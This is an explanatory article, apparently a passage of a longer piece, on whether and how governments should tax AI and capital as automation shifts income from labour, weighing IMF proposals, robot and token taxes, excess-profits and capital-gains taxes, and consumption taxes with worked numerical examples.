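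More conventional robot taxes are no more practical. Irwin and colleagues discuss a levy that applies when automation leads to layoffs, and a rule that denies firms deductions for investing in automation. They rate both as hard to audit, much as the IMF economists would expect.

### Slowing AI or raising money

Supporters of AI taxes often want both to protect jobs and to raise revenue, but a tax that reduces AI use also leaves less to tax. Suppose firms' use of AI responds to its price with an elasticity of 2.5, the figure the IMF economists use for substitution between automated capital and workers. A 10 percent tax would then cut use by about a fifth and raise about 8 percent of what firms had been spending on AI. A 67 percent tax would cut use by about 70 percent and raise about 19 percent of the original spending, and any higher rate would raise less. If firms respond less to price,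 the tax raises more but protects fewer jobs.

Governments therefore have to decide what a tax is for before they choose which tax to use, and many politicians have decided neither. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Senator Mark Kelly wants AI companies to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" but would not say how, except that a tax was possible. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for an AI tax across Europe and admitted he was unsure how to design it.

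Raising revenue seems to be becoming a more common motive for taxing AI. McElroy (2026), in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*, reported on the idea of using a token tax to help improve Britain's public finances. Even OpenAI has suggested new taxes on automated labour, according to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*. It also proposed incentives for firms to keep and retrain their workers, which would be easier to administer because firms already report wages.

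### Where the IMF stands in late 2026

IMF staff still prefer helping workers change jobs over trying to slow the technology's adoption. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend retraining, better job matching and wage insurance, citing a forthcoming paper by Dabla-Norris, Garcia-Macia and Nguyen, who also co-wrote the note. The citation suggests that Garcia-Macia has continued to work on the question. Hebous and Klemm (2026), in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, go further and call AI-specific taxes ill-suited, partly because people ultimately bear the burden of any tax. They would rather capture the economic rents of the digital economy. Brollo and colleagues cite earlier work by Hebous on taxing excess profits.

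Special taxes on AI have still come up at IMF events, however. About 50 people took part in the IMF's scenario exercise in December 2025, and their ideas for replacing lost revenue included taxes on AI use or computing power, according to InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. These were not IMF recommendations. At the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in October 2026, a session on taxation in the AI era covered charges on computing power, energy and AI subscriptions, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). A month later, the IMF was still not proposing an AI tax, according to Mann.

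At that session, Adrian Brown, the founder of the Windfall Trust, described its model of what would happen in OECD countries if AI displaced about 30 percent of workers within ten years. The Trust's experts had helped design the IMF's scenario exercise. In the model, government revenue fell by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent when income and profits also moved abroad. If that is right, at least half of the loss comes from countries using AI whose profits they can't tax. Collecting tax where customers use AI, as Irwin and colleagues suggest, would address this loss much better than taxing local data centres.

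### Whether the disruption has arrived

Brollo and colleagues' conclusion could change if transition costs proved high, but so far there is little evidence that they will. In October 2026, Georgieva still saw no apparent effect of AI on the job market as a whole, though she expected changes in the nature of work to accelerate. Weaker demand for highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific is a warning sign, but employers there also want more workers who can use AI. Irwin and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found worse job prospects for early-career workers in exposed occupations, but steady prospects for experienced workers.

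None of this measures transition costs directly. A country could lose many jobs and still have no reason to tax AI if the displaced workers quickly found others that paid as well. It would be more useful to know how long they stay unemployed and how much pay they lose in their next job. Participants in the IMF's workshop gave one reason to expect both to get worse, which is that retraining is less reliable when the occupations people retrain for are shrinking too.

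Waiting for clear evidence also has a drawback, because a tax that helps only during the transition has to start early in it. A government could fairly quickly make companies deduct software costs over a longer period, since it already has rules for those deductions, but it might need years to define and enforce a new tax on AI.

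## Raising more from capital income and corporate profits

Brollo and colleagues give two main reasons for taxing capital income more heavily. Capital income goes to far fewer people than labour income does, and governments that tax capital lightly lose revenue when income moves from wages to profits. AI strengthens both reasons if it lowers labour's share of income.

### Inequality and revenue

In the European countries that Brollo and colleagues examined, the top tenth of capital income recipients received 60 to 95 percent of all capital income, while the top tenth of labour income recipients received only 20 to 30 percent of all labour income. These are not necessarily the same people, since a retired couple living on savings can rank high for capital income and fairly low for income overall. Pension funds also hold shares for people who own little else. For that reason, Bastani and Waldenström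 (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, think it is unclear how the profits of large AI companies would affect inequality. Even so, capital income is so much more concentrated than labour income that a higher capital share would very probably increase inequality.

As before, the revenue loss is the income that moves times the gap between the two tax rates. If 5 points of national income move from wages taxed at 35 percent to profits taxed at 25 percent, the government loses revenue equal to 0.5 percent of national income before any growth. If workers started with 60 percent of national income, the loss is about 1.6 percent of revenue.

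The loss is larger if some of the profit goes abroad. If 2 of the 5 points go to a foreign AI company that pays no tax in the country, the government loses the full 35 percent on those 2 points, and the total loss doubles to 1 percent of national income.

The Windfall Trust model that Adrian Brown presented to the IMF, in which 30 percent of workers are displaced, implies larger losses: about 1 percent of national income at the example's tax rates, or about 2.5 percent when profits also move abroad. Adding welfare costs brings the total strain on budgets to at least 10 percent of revenue, according to bangkokbiznews.

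The Trust's researchers Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated six scenarios for an average OECD country in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. Depending on the assumptions, revenue over ten years ranged from roughly flat to 15 percent lower, or 28 percent lower after paying for support for displaced workers. The scenario with roughly flat revenue assumes that 12 percent of workers lose their jobs and that the gains mostly stay in the country, according to the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*. Ieong and colleagues say the scenarios are not predictions. Because the range is so wide, they are more useful for stress-testing a budget than for choosing a tax rate.

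The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that most displaced workers will find other jobs, so governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall. Ieong and colleagues reply that governments that wait for proof of mass displacement may be left with only drastic options, such as austerity or default.

Bastani and Waldenström doubt that the shift towards capital has happened outside the United States. They measure labour's share of income after subtracting depreciation, the income that owners must spend on replacing worn-out assets. This share was fairly stable in most OECD countries between 1995 and 2021, and seems to have risen in France, Italy and the United Kingdom. They conclude that there is no need yet to rebalance taxes from labour to capital.

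The labour share can fall without owners gaining, because depreciation can absorb the difference. Suppose workers get 60 of an income of 100, depreciation takes 15 and owners keep 25. If firms switch to software that wears out faster, workers might get 57, depreciation might take 20 and owners would keep 23. The labour share before depreciation falls from 60 to 57 percent, but the share after depreciation rises slightly, from 70.6 to 71.3 percent. The income workers lose goes to replacing software, so a higher tax on owners' income would not recover it.

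This weakens the claim that automation has already eroded the tax base. But the data stop before firms began to use generative AI widely. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to speed up the decline of the American labour share.

### The corporate tax and the global minimum

The IMF economists' first measure is a stronger corporate income tax. A company pays it before the profit reaches the shareholders, so it works like the tax an employer withholds from wages. It also covers foreign shareholders and people who would otherwise hide their dividends. Its main weakness is that multinationals can report profits in low-tax countries, especially profits from software and patents, and that governments cut their rates to compete.

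The global minimum tax is meant to limit this competition. It covers groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If such a group earns $100 million in a country and pays $5 million in tax there, it owes roughly another $10 million, leaving aside an allowance for payroll and physical assets. The low-tax country has the first right to collect this top-up, followed by the parent company's home country and then other countries where the group operates. Brollo and colleagues hoped the minimum tax would let governments reverse earlier cuts in corporate tax.

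The agreement now constrains American companies much less. The United States objected to other countries topping up the tax on its multinationals, and in January 2026 the participating countries accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. Groups with American parents now face a top-up only from the country where they earn the profit, alongside America's own tax on foreign profits. Low-tax countries also have less reason to collect the top-up from American groups, because other governments will no longer collect it if they don't. Since many of the largest AI companies are American, the minimum tax supports the 2024 advice less reliably than it did when the IMF economists wrote it.

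Tax competition hasn't ended. A chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) on how one country's corporate tax affects others finds that multinationals still move both profits and investment to reduce their tax, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*. interest.co.nz's *Policies to curb tax avoidance are changing how countries court global business* (2026) reports that the IMF also sees profits and investment aligning more closely. If so, a country that raises its corporate tax runs less risk of losing profits on paper and more risk of losing data centres and offices.

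### Excess profits

Brollo and colleagues also suggest a supplementary tax on excess profits. It would exempt a normal return on a company's capital and apply an extra rate to the remaining profit. If the normal return is 5 percent and a company with $1 billion of capital earns $150 million, the extra rate applies to $100 million. In principle, this does not discourage investment, because a project that earns only the normal return owes no extra tax.

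Economic rents are hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose a normal return is 5 percent and ten AI start-ups each invest $100 million. Nine lose everything and one takes in $1,050 million. Together the investors have earned 5 percent, so there is no rent, but the successful company looks hugely profitable. A 25 percent tax on what it earns above a normal return would take about $236 million and leave the investors with a loss overall. The government could fix this by paying the nine failed companies 25 percent of their shortfall from a normal return, which also comes to about $236 million. The tax would then raise nothing, as it should when there are no rents. Governments seldom refund losses like this, and Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider equal treatment of gains and losses difficult to implement.

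There is more profit to tax. American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30 percent, in a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026), though nobody knows how much of that growth is rent. OpenAI has called for higher taxes on profits and capital gains, as well as measures aimed at sustained returns from AI, according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. The IMF economists would rather tax excess profits in every industry, which avoids the need to define an AI company. They also want countries to coordinate, because companies can easily move intangible assets. In 2025, however, governments made few broad tax rises and many on narrow bases, including corporate surtaxes on particular sectors, according to the OECD.

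### Evasion, capital gains and credits for workers

Better enforcement is the least controversial of the measures. Banks in many countries now automatically report foreign customers' accounts, and governments pass the information to the customers' home countries. Brollo and colleagues credit this with reducing offshore evasion and expect AI to help tax offices use the data. Better enforcement should also make higher tax rates more effective, since fewer people can escape them by hiding money, but it doesn't affect income that the law leaves untaxed.

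Capital gains are the most important example of such income. Most countries tax a gain only when the owner sells, and the delay lowers the effective tax rate. Suppose an investor puts $100 into shares that grow by 7 percent a year for 30 years, and the tax rate is 25 percent. If the government taxed the gain every year, she would have about $464 at the end. If it taxed the gain only on sale, she would have $596, the same as if it had taxed the gain every year at about 12 percent. In the United States, if she dies still holding the shares, her heirs can sell them for $761 and owe no tax on the gain, because the law resets the purchase price to the market value at her death.

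AI fortunes are likely to consist largely of unrealized capital gains, since founders and early investors mostly hold shares that have risen in value. Raising the tax rate on sales alone would give them another reason not to sell. Taxing gains at death would close the biggest loophole, while charging interest on postponed tax would offset the benefit of delay. Brollo and colleagues recommend "enhancing" the taxation of capital gains but do not choose between such designs. A tax at death would also require a way to value shares in private companies and a way for heirs to pay without selling the business.

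Targeted tax credits, the remaining measure, cost money instead of raising it. The IMF economists think a general cut in labour taxes may be too expensive, so they suggest credits for low-paid workers or for employers who create jobs. A credit paid to workers slows automation only if it lowers employers' costs, for example because people accept lower wages when the government tops them up. Brollo and colleagues think this tends to happen with America's Earned Income Tax Credit. Firms can abuse job credits by relabelling existing positions as new. Credits for the low-paid would do little for the better-paid office workers whom generative AI threatens most.

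### Taxing the return to saving

A traditional objection to taxing capital income is that the tax takes a larger share of savings the longer people hold them. At a return of 5 percent, $1 becomes $4.32 after 30 years. A 25 percent tax on the return reduces that to $3.02, so the saver loses 30 percent of what she could have spent. After 60 years she loses 51 percent. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that, under certain conditions, a government can redistribute more efficiently by taxing earnings alone. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd concluded in the 1980s that the best tax on capital falls to zero in the long run.

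The IMF economists reply that these results depend on unrealistic conditions. They cite Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning, who re-examined Chamley and Judd's models in 2020. Straub and Werning found that in Judd's model, the best long-run tax on capital is well above zero if people are fairly unwilling to shift spending from one year to another. If people are more willing, the best tax does fall to zero, but only after a period of high rates that can last centuries.

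Atkinson and Stiglitz's result also assumes that people differ only in how much they can earn. Bastani and Waldenström point out that two people on the same salary can have very different wealth and returns, and that a tax on earnings can't redistribute between them. This matters for AI because one of the two may simply have bought the right shares early. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, adds that the zero-tax result assumes nobody has made any saving choices yet. In practice, people have already saved and will decide whether to save more, so a tax on existing wealth does less damage than one on future saving.

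Bastani and Waldenström accept that taxing capital can make sense, but they are more cautious than the IMF economists about timing and about making taxes more progressive. They note that AI helped less skilled workers most in early studies. In one study of customer support, an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 percent, almost entirely through gains among less experienced workers. If AI narrows pay gaps, there is less reason for a steeper tax on wages. They would also rather tackle monopoly profits through competition policy and data regulation than through tax. That seems right where regulators can act quickly, but an excess-profits tax would still raise money where they can't.

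### Consumption taxes first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, agree that governments have to rely less on taxing work. In their model, a labour tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, this maximum falls from 46 to 26 percent of output when the labour share falls from 60 to 30 percent.

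Korinek and Lockwood would replace this revenue mainly with consumption taxes. A 25 percent consumption tax takes $20 from anyone who spends $100, whether the money came from wages or existing wealth, but it does not reduce the return to saving. A person with $100 can buy $80 of goods today, or save at 5 percent and buy $84 of goods next year, which is still a 5 percent return. A 20 percent tax on capital income would cut that return to 4 percent. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax in a way that makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

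Relying on consumption taxes has serious practical limits. The United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise all its current revenue from a consumption tax, and high rates encourage evasion. A sudden increase would hit retired people living on savings. Poorer households also spend a larger share of their income, so the government would have to compensate them through transfers. Brown warned at the IMF session that the consumption tax base would also shrink if AI made some services free.

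Korinek and Lockwood accept much of this. They find that once a government can't raise its consumption tax any further, some tax on the normal return to capital becomes desirable, especially if the government can't separate normal returns from rents. In a distant scenario where AI systems reinvest most of their output, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly, at about 4 percent a year in their simplest model. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

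Korinek and Lockwood therefore disagree with the IMF economists mainly about taxing the normal return. Both sets of proposals would tax rents, and Korinek and Lockwood think the corporate income tax can help do so. Countries that already have a value-added tax can follow their advice fairly easily. The United States has no federal value-added tax, so taxing capital gains at death may well be easier there than building a new consumption tax.

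### Who pays a capital tax when machines replace workers

Economists usually expect workers to bear part of a tax on capital, because it leaves them with fewer tools and so lowers their wages. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, illustrate this with hammers. When there aren't enough hands to use them, hammers become less valuable and hands become more valuable. They argue that advanced AI and robotics will end this relationship. If machines can do everything workers do, another machine does not make workers more productive, so taxing machines does not lower their pay. They conclude that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme".

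Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both this conclusion and the prediction that the labour share will fall to zero. He thinks the usual economics holds until robots have completely taken over, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*.

A standard production model helps to locate the disagreement. If a tax reduces the amount of capital slightly and employment stays the same, then

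percentage fall in wages = (capital share / σ) × percentage fall in capital

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With a capital share of 40 percent and σ equal to 1, a 10 percent fall in capital lowers wages by about 4 percent. With σ at 2.5, the figure in the IMF economists' simulation, wages fall by only about 1.6 percent. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, σ is infinite and wages don't fall at all.

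But if σ stays at 2.5 while the capital share rises to 95 percent, the same fall in capital lowers wages by about 3.8 percent, almost as much as in the first case. So Trammell and Patel's conclusion requires machines to be nearly perfect substitutes for people in practically all work, not just a tiny labour share. As long as some jobs still need people, Albrecht's objection has merit. Even if wages fall, workers could gain overall if the government gave them the revenue. A capital tax would also have to be global, or nearly so, to stop capital from moving away, and the American exemption from the minimum tax suggests this would be difficult.

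### The IMF's October 2026 advice

The IMF's latest *Fiscal Monitor*, its twice-yearly report on public finances, takes a more growth-oriented approach to taxing companies. It estimates that typical corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent, Lawder reports. It favours letting companies deduct investment immediately while continuing to tax economic rents. In the long run, this could raise the capital stock by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income ones, and GDP by 2.1 to 2.7 percent.

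As the earlier software example showed, immediate deductions leave a break-even investment untaxed, while the government still collects tax on rents. Companies must not also deduct interest, because the government would then subsidise investments financed by debt.

The estimated gains are much larger than those from America's permanent immediate deduction for equipment. Enache, of the Tax Foundation, cites projections that the deduction will raise the American capital stock by 1 percent and GDP by 0.6 percent. The IMF's reform is probably broader, and American deductions were already generous. The IMF's figures imply that 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of a percent, as in a textbook model where capital and labour complement each other. In the simplest version of that model, wages rise by the same percentage as output. Workers would gain less if much of the new capital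 replaced them.

If the immediate deduction covered every asset, it would end the bias the 2024 note measured. Software, computers and buildings would all face a marginal effective tax rate (METR) of zero when shareholders finance them. This would satisfy the note's narrower advice to reconsider deductions that are more generous for labour-replacing assets than for others. Taxing rents also fits the note's proposal on excess profits.

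Taxes would still affect the choice between software and a worker, because wages would still bear income and payroll taxes. Most countries now tax software more heavily than buildings, which works like a mild automation tax, and the 2026 reform would end this. That would be welcome if AI mostly helps workers, but it would remove a restraint on automation if AI displaces them quickly.

A government could also reduce the imbalance by using revenue from the tax on rents to lower payroll taxes. But immediate deductions reduce revenue in the first years, when displaced workers may need the most help.
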